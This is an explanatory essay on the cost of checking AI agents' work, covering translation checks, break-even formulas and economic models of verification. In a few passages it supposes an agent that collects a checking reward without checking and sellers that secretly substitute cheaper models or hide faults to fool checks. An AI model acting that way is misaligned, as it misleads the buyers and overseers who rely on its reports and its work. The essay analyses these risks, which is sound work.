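# When checking AI agents costs more than the work they do

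## What has to be checked when agents work for each other

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over several steps with little human direction. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to follow instructions and produce writing, code or commands. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes the loop that distinguishes an agent from a model answering a single question. The agent plans how to make progress, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment account, observes the outcome and repeats. For the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, an agent also acts on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation that gives the agent its task and answers for what it does.

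*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists four options for an agent with a task: do the work itself, or delegate it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, an outside agent it already trusts, or an agent it has never dealt with. The options differ in cost and level of confidence, and checking matters most for the last.

*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical job between strangers. The buying agent searches a registry and picks a provider. The two agree on the requirements and a price, and the buyer locks the money in escrow, an account that pays out only when a set condition is met. The provider delivers the work, and an evaluator, often another AI model, compares it with the requirements. The evaluator's approval releases the money. Even when every step works as designed, the buyer can still pay for bad work, because payment depends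 on the approval and not directly on the quality of the work.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent economy as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy is dense when it has many agents, many small transactions and long chains of subcontracting. When Mastercard (2026) launched a payment service for this trade in June, it expected "very high volumes, very small values", with some payments of only fractions of a cent. In its example, a florist asks an agent to put a new shop online, and the agent buys a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages from different providers.

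Any of those providers may also subcontract. If agent A hires B and B hires C, A has no contract with C and usually can't see C's work. A has to rely on B to check C, and then confirm that B did. Every extra link adds a hand-over at which somebody either pays for a check or goes without one, and the agents work too fast for a person to watch each step.

Agents mostly don't work for each other yet. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that many ran several agents but few had deliberately connected them. The main exception was coding, where one agent hands out parts of a job to temporary agents. But comparing the cost of checking with the cost of the work is as relevant to one purchase as to a million, and the comparison is easier to follow with one.

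### Three questions about one paragraph

Suppose nobody at a clinic reads Spanish, and the clinic's agent needs a paragraph of English vaccination advice translated into Spanish. It pays one cent to a translation agent that says it uses a well-known, expensive model, and receives the translation a second later.

The obvious check is whether the translation is right. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) put 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish in almost the same position as a buyer who cannot read the output. Each looked at 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance and decided whether they were safe to pass to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. The participants were better at recognising good translations than at spotting bad ones, although a safety check most needs to catch the bad ones. They improved when they saw the Spanish translated back into English,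 and improved more with a table of questions answered once from the original and once from the translation. A buyer who cannot read the output can therefore still check it, but has to buy more work, such as a back-translation, to do so.

How much has to be checked depends on the kind of task. Sun and colleagues separate objective tasks, which come with a condition that a program can test, from subjective ones, which need judgement. Translating a paragraph involves both. A few lines of code can confirm that the phone number is intact, but it takes judgement to tell whether the wording would frighten a patient away.

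The clinic might also ask whether the advertised model did the translating. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes model substitution, in which a seller bills for a large model but secretly runs a smaller one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested for this among unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. They sent queries to 24 endpoints (the addresses at which a customer's program reaches a model) belonging to three popular resellers, and compared the replies with the known response patterns of the advertised models. The replies failed to match in 45.83% of cases. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when the researchers reached it through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The matching test is probabilistic, so a failure is evidence of substitution but not proof, though accuracy this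 low is a problem for customers who rely on the medical answers, whatever the cause.

Another thing to check is who answers for the translation agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for traceable identity, meaning that others can establish "which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorisation". Without it, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an organisation that accepts an unregistered agent knows nothing about its counterparty. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information about fares that its chatbot had given a passenger. The passenger could bring that claim because he knew whose chatbot it was. Customers of the resellers would often struggle to do the same, because individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified.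 As of late 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether the proposed identity schemes for agents would work at scale.

A yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. If a bilingual nurse reads the paragraph and finds it correct, the seller may still have used a cheap model that coped with an easy text but will fail on next week's page about drug interactions. If the clinic obtains proof that the advertised model ran, that model might still have made a mistake, such as leaving the English word "once" in "once a day", which a Spanish reader will take to mean eleven. If the seller turns out to be a registered company, the clinic knows where to complain but not whether the dose is correct. And even if the right model produced a correct paragraph, a patient's details in the text could leak, and the clinic might have nobody to pursue.

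The answer to one of these questions can make an answer to another more likely, but it can't settle it. A better model is more likely to translate correctly, and a company with a reputation to protect has a reason to take care. Sun and colleagues examined 12 systems and standards for agent commerce and found none that fully guarantees that accepted work meets the agreed requirements. Seven offer such a guarantee under extra conditions, such as trust in a third party. Five offer none, although at least three of these only authorise payments and were not designed to judge the work.

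### What a check costs

Checking has its own bill, and the fee for running the check is only one item on it.

Some of the cost comes before the first check, because somebody has to write the specification, build the tests or register the agent. The cost per task falls when a buyer can spread this setup over many tasks, which good design makes easier. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese identity scheme that verifies each person once and then requires only a small linking step for each agent the person creates.

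Each check then takes compute, human time or money, and the amount varies widely even among automated checks. *VeriCUA* (2026) presents a checker for agents that operate computers. It makes tens of model and tool calls to assess one piece of work, about ten times as many as a checker that only prompts a model for a verdict. The same work may also be checked many times. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) observes that an author builds a scientific paper's argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Agents in a chain likewise have to repeat checks if they do not trust one another's.

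Checking adds delay as well as expense. If a translation takes a second to produce and ten minutes to review, the user waits more than ten minutes for it. *VeriCUA* recommends its thorough method for filtering finished work but advises against it for interactive use.

Checks also make mistakes, which two rates measure. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a check catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. If 50 of 1,000 translated paragraphs are wrong, a check with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% catches 40 of the bad paragraphs and misses 10. It also rejects 95 good ones, so most of the paragraphs it rejects are good. The buyer pays for those good paragraphs again, and an honest seller goes unpaid or starts a dispute.

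Researchers often publish figures that are close to these rates but not identical, so the figures need careful reading. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on translations from English into Russian. A professional linguist found 65% of the severe errors that a fellow expert had marked. One call to an AI model found 75%, and a combination of several models found 82%, at roughly a twentieth of the cost of expert checking. Those are detection rates, counted per error. About 71% of the combined checker's severe flags matched an expert's. That figure is the precision of the flags, and a false alarm rate can't be calculated from it without knowing how many good passages the checker correctly let through. Professionals also often disagree about what counts as a severe error, as the linguist's 65% shows, so each of these rates depends on whose marks serve as the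 standard.

Put together, the cost of checking one task is

checking cost = S/n + c + d + p × r

where S is the set-up cost, n the number of tasks that share it, c the cost of running one check, d the cost of the delay, p the chance that a delivery is good and the check rejects it anyway, and r the cost of each such rejection. Dividing the result by the task cost, which is what it costs to have the work done once, gives the cost ratio. Above 1, the check costs more than the work.

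Two invented tasks show how much the ratios can differ. In one, an agent pays 50 cents to have a supplier's price list converted into a shop's format, and a short program checks whether every product and price was carried over. In the other, the clinic pays one cent for a paragraph, as before, and has several AI models check it for errors, with the same 10% false alarm rate.

| | Price list | Translated paragraph |
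|---|---|---|
| Task cost | 50 cents | 1 cent |
| Set-up, per task | 2 cents ($2 over 100 lists) | 0.5 cents ($5 over 1,000 paragraphs) |
| Running the check | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| Delay | 1 cent | 0.2 cents |
| False alarms | 1 cent | 0.3 cents |
| Checking cost | 5 cents | 3 cents |
| Cost ratio | 0.1 | 3 |

Checking the paragraph costs less than the other check, but the ratio of checking cost to work cost is thirty times higher because the paragraph costs almost nothing to produce. The ratio is also sensitive to n, the number of paragraphs ordered. If the clinic needs only ten, set-up costs 50 cents per paragraph and the ratio rises above 50, which is roughly what to expect from a single small deal with a stranger.

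When a human does the checking, it costs much more relative to the work. *TransLaw* (2025) puts the cost of translating an 11,585-word Hong Kong court judgment with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at about 39 cents. Human editing at the standard rate of 4 cents a word would cost about $463, nearly 1,200 times as much. Editing includes correcting the text, so a reader who only had to approve or reject the translation might charge less, but the price would be very unlikely to fall by a factor of a thousand.

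A check can be worth paying for even when the ratio is above 1, depending on how much damage a bad output would do. For example, it is worth spending 3 cents to keep a patient from taking eleven doses. A break-even rule can weigh the check's cost against the potential damage. For small, safe, routine jobs, however, the overhead of contracts and checks can exceed the value of the task. Tomašev and colleagues conclude in their paper on delegation that jobs below some level of complexity should skip these formal procedures altogether.

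That floor moves as prices change. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the economy as a race between two costs: the cost of automating a task, which falls exponentially, and the cost of verifying the result, which stays high because it takes human time and attention. But Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make it cheaper to enforce contracts and verify identities. Both could be right, because the parts of a checking cost don't all depend on the same things. Suppose AI models become ten times cheaper and the clinic's paragraph costs a tenth of a cent. A check made entirely of model calls also becomes ten times cheaper, so the ratio of checking cost to work cost stays the same. A check that still costs 3 cents now costs thirty times as much as the work. A bilingual reader at 4 cents a word still charges $4 for a 100-word paragraph, so the ratio rises from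 400 to 4,000.

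## When a check is worth what it costs

A check is worth buying if it prevents more damage than it costs, and a short formula shows how much damage that is. Suppose an agent buys a piece of work that is wrong with probability p. If the buyer uses a wrong output as if it were right, it loses L. For each error that a check catches, the buyer pays R to have the work redone instead of losing L. With a detection rate of d, this saves p·d·(L − R) per task on average. False alarms take some of the saving back. With a false alarm rate of f, redoing good work costs (1 − p)·f·R on average. The most a buyer should pay for the check is the difference:

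value of the check = p·d·(L − R) − (1 − p)·f·R

The letters p and d had other meanings in the formula for checking cost. That formula also included a charge for false alarms. A buyer comparing that cost with the value above should leave out the charge, because the value already accounts for false alarms.

### The loss matters more than the price of the work

Suppose a task costs 10 cents to do or redo and has a 5% chance of error. A check catches 80% of errors and rejects 5% of good work. If a wrong result would do $1 of damage, each caught error saves 90 cents after paying for the redo. The check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 90 = 3.6 cents per task and wastes about 0.5 cents on false alarms, so it is worth about 3 cents. If a wrong result would do $100 of damage, the same check is worth about $4.

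| Loss from an accepted error | Most the check is worth | Multiple of the task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | less than nothing | none |
| $1 | 3.1 cents | 0.3 |
| $10 | 39 cents | 3.9 |
| $100 | $3.99 | 40 |

The task, the seller and the check are the same in every row. If the cost of doing or redoing the work fell tenfold, to 1 cent, the check would still be worth about $4 with $100 at stake. A check priced at $2 would still be a good buy, although its cost ratio would rise from 20 to 200. The cost ratio compares the checking bill with the bill for the work, but the decision to pay for a check should depend on the loss at stake.

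When redoing the work is cheap and false alarms are rare, the rule simplifies to checking whenever the possible loss is more than 1/(p·d) times the cost of the check. The clinic's one-cent paragraph needed a 3-cent check. If 5% of paragraphs are wrong (p) and the check catches 80% of those (d), the multiple is 25, so the check pays for itself once a bad paragraph would do about 75 cents of harm, which a wrong dose easily exceeds.

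A check is also worth less when the seller makes fewer errors. With $1 at stake, a check worth 3 cents on a seller who is wrong 5% of the time is worth only 0.2 cents on one who is wrong 1% of the time. Below an error rate of about 0.7%, even a free check does more harm than good, because nearly everything it rejects is correct.

The sum therefore has to include false alarms. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, if false alarms had no cost or limit, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything. Under the break-even rule, that strategy (d and f both at 100%) has a value of p·L − R. With $1 at stake, the rule correctly shows a loss of 5 cents a task. With $100 at stake, the strategy appears to gain $4.90 a task, which is more than the real check gains.

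That odd result arises because the rule assumes the second attempt is always right. If flawless work were available for 10 cents, the buyer should have ordered it in the first place. A more cautious buyer assumes the redone work is wrong as often as the original and adds that risk to R. Rejecting everything then wastes 10 cents a task, and the real check is worth 2.7 cents with $1 at stake and $3.55 with $100. This correction lowers the check's value by between a tenth and a seventh, which is small next to the uncertainty about p and L in most real purchases.

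Factories reached a similar rule decades ago. According to Baudin (2017), the statistician W. Edwards Deming dismissed the inspection of samples from each shipment as a waste of money in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, and proposed a tipping point between inspecting nothing and inspecting everything. The logic carries over to a stream of similar tasks. If checking one of them is worth the price, so is checking the next, and if it isn't, checking half of them only halves the waste. (Random audits meant to deter cheating rest on a different calculation, because there the seller's error rate depends on the checking.)

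Papadakis (1985) examined several manufacturing cases and found that practice followed Deming's criterion, and that full inspection saved money where the criterion called for it. The criterion holds only if the factory monitors its process continuously and keeps out any batch made while the process was out of control. A buyer of agent work rarely has comparable controls. The seller can switch to a cheaper model overnight, changing p without notice. Deming hoped that better processes would eventually make full inspection unnecessary, but in several of the cases Papadakis examined, it stayed necessary indefinitely.

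### Check, accept unchecked, or don't delegate

A buyer who decides against a check can accept the work unchecked, do the job itself, or go without it. Doctors face the same choice when they suspect a disease. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two cutoffs for the probability that a patient is ill. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower cutoff and treat without further tests above the upper one. A test makes sense only between the two, where its result could change the decision.

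Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derives the same kind of rule for readers of scientific papers, who can ignore a paper, verify it or trust it. A correct result is worth V, an incorrect one does damage D, and a check costs c. The author's reputation, ρ, is the probability that the paper is correct. Ignoring the paper yields nothing, and trusting it yields ρV − (1 − ρ)D. Verifying it yields ρV − c, because the reader discards any paper that fails the check, which Kuhle at first assumes is perfect. The reader should therefore ignore authors with a reputation below c/V, trust those above 1 − c/D, and verify the rest. As c rises, the two cutoffs move closer together, and they meet at c = VD/(V + D). If c is any higher, checking is not worthwhile, whatever the author's reputation.

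A buyer of agent work usually has to pay for the work before checking it, so the lower cutoff should include the price of the work too. Suppose the 10-cent task is worth 50 cents if it is right and does $1 of damage if it is wrong, and a perfect check costs 3 cents. The buyer should turn away sellers who are right less than 26% of the time (13 cents for the work and the check, divided by 50 cents), accept work unchecked from those who are right more than 97% of the time, and check everyone in between. If the check costs 20 cents, the range for checking narrows to between 60% and 80%. Above about 27 cents, checking is never worthwhile, and the buyer should hire only sellers who are right more than about 73% of the time.

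When a check is expensive, bad work goes undetected and sellers without a strong record get no work, even if they are good. The second effect matters in a market full of new agents, because a newcomer who never gets hired can't build a record.

Kuhle then considers many papers competing for the same readers, who have a fixed amount of attention. Authors write more as writing takes less effort. Checking one paper takes attention away from others, and that attention becomes more valuable as the number of papers grows. As the effort of writing approaches zero, so does the share of papers that anyone verifies, and readers use or ignore a paper on its author's reputation alone. The range of authors who get checked widens only if AI reduces the attention a check needs by a larger proportion than it reduces the effort of writing.

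Kuhle's results are theoretical, but he points to an experiment by Huber and colleagues that shows how much reputation already counts. Referees judged the same paper, and 23% recommended rejection when they saw only the name of its Nobel laureate co-author, 48% when they saw no name, and 65% when they saw only the name of a junior co-author. The rest of the argument fits a company whose agents all wait for the same few human reviewers. It fits automated checks less well, because a buyer can get more of those by paying for more computing.

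### When the checker has less to lose than the employer

So far, the party that decides on the check has also been the party that suffers the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) separates these roles. In its model, an institution gives a task to a worker, who can do it by hand or pass it to an AI. The institution judges the result without seeing how the worker produced it.

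The worker chooses a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, written (d, s). Here d is the probability of delegating the task to the AI, and has nothing to do with the detection rate. The other number, s, is the effort that the worker puts into checking the AI's output. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. The AI succeeds with probability p_a and the worker with probability p_w. The worker gains b from a success and loses ℓ from a failure, and doing the task by hand costs C_w in effort. Checking with effort s costs C_v(s) and catches a share φ(s) of the AI's errors. What checking adds to the worker's payoff is the surplus function:

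Φ(s) = (1 − p_a)·((b + ℓ)·p_w − C_w)·φ(s) − C_v(s)

This is the break-even rule in different notation and without false alarms. The error probability is 1 − p_a and the detection rate is φ(s). The term in large brackets is the loss avoided minus the cost of redoing the work, adjusted for the chance that the worker's own attempt fails. But the worker now chooses the detection rate, and a rational worker keeps adding effort until a little more would cost more than it saves.

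In the default example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A success is worth 8 to the worker and a failure costs 6. A skill called β sets how efficiently the worker does the task by hand, with C_w = 5(1 − β), and a skill called α sets how well the worker checks, with φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs). Each unit of checking effort costs 1. For a worker with β = 0.5, doing the task by hand costs 2.5 and the surplus becomes

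Φ(s) = 2.8·φ(s) − s

The first small amount of effort catches errors at a rate of 2α per unit, which is worth 5.6α per unit to the worker and costs 1. If α is below 1/5.6, or about 0.18, even that first effort is worth less than it costs, so the worker delegates the task and checks nothing. With α at 0.18, full effort would still catch about a quarter of the errors, but that would be worth only 0.74 to the worker and would cost 1.

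The institution has more at stake than the worker. It gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears only 30% of the worker's effort cost. When this worker does the task by hand, the institution's payoff is 6.75 and the worker's is 2. When the worker gives it to the AI and doesn't check the result, the worker's payoff rises to 3.1 and the institution's falls to 4.9. The worker knows exactly how often the AI fails, and accepts ten more failures in every hundred tasks because the institution bears most of the loss.

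A slightly more skilled worker starts to check, with effort rising gradually from zero as α passes 0.18. But the worker still checks too little at first, and the institution remains worse off than under manual work until α reaches about 0.37.

The abrupt changes that Huang and colleagues emphasise happen among workers who are fast at doing the task by hand (β of 0.72 or more). The worker's payoff is linear in d, so the best choice is always to delegate everything or nothing. Take a worker with β = 0.8, for whom manual work costs only 1. Delegating without checks is worse than doing the job by hand, so the worker delegates only if checking is good enough to make up the difference. The worker does every task by hand until α reaches about 0.35. Just above that, the worker passes every task to the AI, checks with an effort of 0.75 and catches about 35% of the errors. A worker just above the threshold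 is therefore worth slightly less to the institution than one just below it, about 7.0 against 7.2, despite being a slightly better checker.

A better AI can have the same effect. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, a worker with β = 0.8 who is poor at checking (α = 0.1) does the task by hand, and the institution gets 7.2. At 70%, the AI is just good enough that the worker prefers to delegate without checking, and the institution gets 6.2.

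The harm to the institution is fairly robust, since it requires only that the worker have less at stake than the employer. The abruptness is less robust, because when Huang and colleagues add a small cost that grows with the square of d, some workers delegate part of the time and the jump becomes a gradual change. They also say they chose the default numbers to make the thresholds visible.

Their only real data come from one clinician diagnosing 38 patient cases, which they acknowledge is an illustration. Converted from the shares they report, the clinician alone got 17 cases right, the AI alone got 14, and the clinician with the AI's help got 15. The AI's help cut the clinician's time per case by about a third. The model would lead us to expect this pattern when checking is weak, but a difference of two cases out of 38 could easily be chance.

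The model describes human workers, but a chain of agents has the same structure. If agent A hires B, and B passes the job to C, B decides how carefully to check C's work while A bears most of the loss. If A can observe the checking, it can reward B for it. In the example with β = 0.5, a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort lowers the skill at which the worker starts to check from about 0.18 to 0.14. That is a modest improvement, and if A can't inspect an agent's records, the agent could collect the reward without checking.

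### Cheap to automate, too expensive to check

Catalini and colleagues apply the same conflict of interest to a whole economy. They line up all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate and give each task i two costs. In the simple version of the model these are

cost to automate = i/K

cost to verify = w·t/S

K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge, so automation gets cheaper as either grows. In the second formula, w is the human expert's wage, t is the feedback delay (the time it takes to learn whether the result was right), and S is the stock of human experience. S divides the delay because an experienced checker can judge a result without waiting for the outcome.

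Firms automate a task when the cost to automate is below the wage w. They can afford to verify it when the cost to verify is below a budget B, the most that anyone will pay for safety on that task. Together the two comparisons sort all tasks into four regimes:

| | Cost to verify below B | Cost to verify above B |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost to automate below w** | Safe Industrial Zone: machines do it and people can afford to check | Runaway Risk Zone: machines do it and nobody can afford to check |
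| **Cost to automate above w** | Human Artisan Zone: people do it and the result is checkable | Pure Tacit Zone: neither automation nor checking is affordable |

Growth in computing moves tasks from the bottom row of the table to the top, but not from right to left. If the wage is 1 and K rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the share of tasks worth automating doubles from 30% to 60%, while the share that people can afford to check stays the same. That share may even shrink, because people gain experience by doing routine work, and machines are taking over that work. In the simple model, if routine work and practice together fall by half, the stock of experience eventually falls by half too, and every check costs twice as much.

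Firms don't stop at the edge of the Safe Industrial Zone, and the model's main warning concerns what happens beyond it. Catalini and colleagues write the harm from unchecked work as

X = (1 − τ)·(1 − s)·L

where L is now the amount of work that agents do, s is the share of it that people can affordably verify, and τ measures how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people want. If agents do 1,000 units of work, people can verify 60% of it and τ is 0.9, then X is 40 units. This work passes its tests and meets its targets, and its faults come to light only after the feedback delay, when someone has already built on it. The authors call it a "Trojan Horse" externality. An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it, as with pollution.

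The break-even rule shows why a firm can profit from leaving work unchecked. In the earlier example of a 10-cent task with $100 at stake, if the firm deploying the agent would bear only $1 of the loss and customers and strangers would bear the other $99, the check is worth about $4 to everyone combined but only about 3 cents to the firm. If the check costs 50 cents, the firm rationally skips it, and a competitor that pays for it has higher costs and little benefit. Catalini and colleagues derive the same result in general form. A firm picks the checking budget that minimises its spending on checks plus its own share of the harm, so the budget rises with the share it bears and falls to the minimum when that share is zero. They add that one firm's checking also produces tools and knowledge that others can use for free, which gives each firm another reason to check too little.

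Catalini described the danger less formally to Seb Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, comparing unverified work to "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes". His example was the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped to drive buyers out of the American stock market within minutes. The paper adds the losses of Zillow, an American property company whose pricing software overvalued houses, and the failure of the Texas power grid in 2021. These cases show that hidden risks can build up behind good figures, but not that skipped checks were the cause. The Texas failure had more to do with a market that didn't pay for resilience than with automation.

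The argument that firms have a private incentive to skip checks is the most convincing part of the paper, because it assumes little more than that a firm doesn't bear the full loss. The claim that human checking will hold back the whole economy needs many more assumptions, and the model supports it less well than the paper's confident tone suggests. The authors don't calibrate the model on data. They take the wage and the budget as given, and sketch the extensions that would explain them but leave the full treatment to a later version. The model therefore shows which way the regimes shift under its assumptions, but not how many tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone today or how fast that number is growing.

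The formula for the cost to verify is also questionable. It multiplies the expert's wage by the feedback delay, so with the same expert, checking work whose faults show up after a year costs about 30 million times as much as checking work whose faults show up after a second. Catalini and colleagues defend this by arguing that the expert is liable for the whole period, even if reading the work takes an hour. But an expert can be liable for hundreds of jobs at once, and the cost of that liability depends on each job's chance of failure and the damage a failure would do, which are p and L in the break-even rule. The delay belongs in the calculation, since errors found late often do more damage and sellers can disappear in the meantime, but there is no obvious reason for the cost of a check to rise in proportion to it.

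Whether a loss of experience makes checks more or less expensive also depends on how experts' pay changes with experience. In one of the sketched extensions, pay rises faster than experience. Taken at face value, this extension implies that a loss of experience would make checks cheaper, which is the opposite of what the core model predicts. The paper offers no evidence on which is right.

The paper also defines the budget B loosely, as the most that anyone will pay for safety, "or the economic value of the task", but these two amounts can differ widely. In the example with $100 at stake, a 10-cent task justified a check costing up to $4. A buyer who refused to spend more on a check than the price of the task would leave unchecked the cheap jobs that can do the most damage.

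The most important difficulty lies in what counts as verification. In this model, once a machine can measure whether work is right, for instance by running a test on a piece of code, that check stops being verification and becomes part of execution. Human checking is what remains. It is then partly true by definition that verification depends on scarce human time, because the model moves every check that escapes the limit into the other category. The program that compared a converted price list with the original would count as execution, although it does just what a buyer wants from a check and costs one cent to run. (The authors do consider using AI as the checker, and warn that it may share the blind spots of the AI it checks.)

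The remaining claim is an empirical one, that the checks only people can do will stay numerous and expensive as machines take over the others. It may well be right for work such as corporate strategy, where years pass before anyone knows whether the advice was good. It is much less certain for the small jobs that agents buy from one another, because many of those jobs come with a condition that a program can test.

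## Why some work is easier to check than to do

Tasks differ widely in how hard they are to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, compares several. A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished grid takes a minute, because you only need to confirm that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. The ratio of checking effort to solving effort is far below 1. For adding two 900-digit numbers, the ratio is about 1, because checking the sum takes about as much work as adding the numbers again. For an essay, it can be well above 1, since tracing every factual statement to its source may take longer than writing the essay. Among Wei's examples, the ratio is highest for a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet does people any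 good would take years.

Wei uses these differences to predict what AI will learn to do. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a reward for the attempts that succeed, so training depends on having some way to score them. His "verifier's law" holds that training AI to do a task gets easier in proportion to how easily the result can be verified, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

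- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes a few seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are

Wei's evidence is that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade met the first four conditions, and that models have solved most of those benchmarks. This is a pattern more than a law, because a benchmark that nobody could score would never have become popular. The fifth condition is also important. For example, no published method can factor a well-chosen 600-digit number in a practical time, although multiplying the factors confirms an answer at once. A wrong guess gives no hint of how wrong it is, so a model has nothing to learn from.

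If the pattern holds, agents will improve fastest at work that is cheap to check and keep making more mistakes at work that is expensive to check. Under the break-even rule, a higher error rate makes a check more valuable, so buyers will most need to check the work that is most expensive to check.

### Problems with answers that are quick to check

Complexity theory, the study of how much work computational problems require, has an exact version of the Sudoku example. A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. It belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check that quickly. If the problem is whether a Sudoku of any given size has a solution, the certificate is the completed grid. Every problem in P is also in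 NP, because a computer that can solve the problem quickly doesn't need a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make them quick to check but slow to solve.

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, warns against using the belief that P ≠ NP to argue that checking is generally easier than solving. NP contains only problems whose answers are quick to check, so the belief implies only that checking is easier than solving among problems already selected for easy checking, which is much less impressive.

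The post's counterexample is the halting problem, which asks whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. It is easy to write a program that stops, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can check, for every possible program, whether it stops.

One commenter replies that a buyer doesn't have to accept every program. If it isn't obvious that a program will stop, the buyer can ask for a simpler one. In terms of the break-even rule, this buyer tolerates a high false alarm rate in exchange for an easy check, which is worthwhile as long as sellers can write simple programs with little extra work.

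Sellers can also make work easier to check by delivering evidence with it. Another commenter gives the example of a product of two primes. Multiplying two 300-digit primes takes an instant, but a buyer who sees only the 600-digit result has no practical way to confirm that it has two prime factors. If the seller also provides the primes, the buyer can multiply them and run a quick test that each is prime. An agent that writes an essay can attach the passage that supports each claim, although the buyer then has to confirm that the passages are genuine.

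A more technical comment in the thread implies that a buyer who can choose how to check a yes-or-no answer never has to spend more than it costs to solve the problem, because the buyer can ignore the seller's evidence and solve it again. This is also why the ratio for the 900-digit sum is about 1. The limit doesn't apply to an essay, because a second essay on the same subject would be different and wouldn't show whether the claims in the first were true.

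All of these examples have an exact definition of a right answer, but most purchases don't. A shop that orders "an attractive product page" has no rule that a program could use to check the page, and writing one might take longer than writing the page. Software tools can prove that code meets a specification, but the buyer first has to express everything it wants in the tool's language, which can be as much work as writing the code. Complexity theory leaves out this work because its problems include the specification. For a buyer, writing the specification is part of the set-up cost, and sometimes the largest part.

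### Dishonest sellers and rare faults

In the Alignment Forum discussion, several commenters point out that it is easy to tell whether most ordinary programs stop. They say the halting example is hard because it requires the right answer for every program, including those written to be confusing. The post's author agrees but thinks this makes matters worse for buyers, because a dishonest seller will look for work that fools the check. In secure software, for example, a reviewer has to search everywhere for a weakness that an attacker can hide in one place.

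The most optimistic commenter answers that a weakness is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, if only by using it to break in. A buyer could therefore pay a second agent to look for faults and check only what that agent reports. But another participant objects that the buyer could fix every reported fault and still not know whether others remain.

For most small purchases the buyer doesn't need to know that. Under the break-even rule, a check only has to catch enough errors to pay for itself. The optimist likewise says that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is often enough. The argument about adversaries matters more for how buyers measure the detection rate. A check that catches 80% of careless mistakes may catch only 20% of deliberate ones, because a cheat chooses faults that the check misses. In the earlier example of a 10-cent task with $10 at stake, that would cut the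 value of the check from 39 cents to about 9.

Even when no one is hiding errors, it is hard to know when to stop checking. Karen Feigh, an engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated systems, explains why in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). People generally know when something they are making is finished, or at least good enough, but someone checking it can't be sure that it contains an error, let alone where to look or what to look for. Finding one starts another round of correcting and rechecking.

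A buyer with rough figures can use the break-even rule to decide when to stop checking. Suppose that 5% of outputs are wrong, an accepted error costs $10, and each checking pass costs 3 cents and finds half of the remaining errors. Leaving aside redone work and false alarms, the first pass prevents about 25 cents of damage per output on average, the second 13 cents, the third 6 cents and the fourth 3 cents. A fifth would prevent less than 2 cents, so the checker should stop after four. If later passes tend to miss the same errors as the first, the checker should stop sooner.

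Feigh also compares the task to airport security, where inspectors miss rare threats more often than common ones because they come to expect to find nothing. As the seller makes fewer errors, a human checker may therefore also catch a smaller share of them, and both changes make the check less valuable.

### Spreading the cost of tests

A buyer can often make work easier to check by preparing beforehand. Wei's examples are the answer key to a mathematics competition and the tests behind LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Reading a stranger's code is tedious, but once somebody has written good tests, a buyer can use them to check any number of attempts at the same exercise in seconds. In the formula for checking cost, writing the tests adds S/n to the cost of each task.

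Consider a wholesaler whose agent buys small conversion programs for 20 cents each. Each program turns one supplier's invoices into the wholesaler's own format. The suppliers' layouts differ, but the same rules apply to every conversion: the lines must add up to the total, the tax must match the rate, and no item may disappear. A test suite for these rules costs $30 to write and 1 cent to run. The cost ratio is

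(S/n + 1 cent) / 20 cents

which falls below 1 once the wholesaler has bought 158 programs. After 1,000 programs the tests cost 4 cents per program, for a ratio of 0.2.

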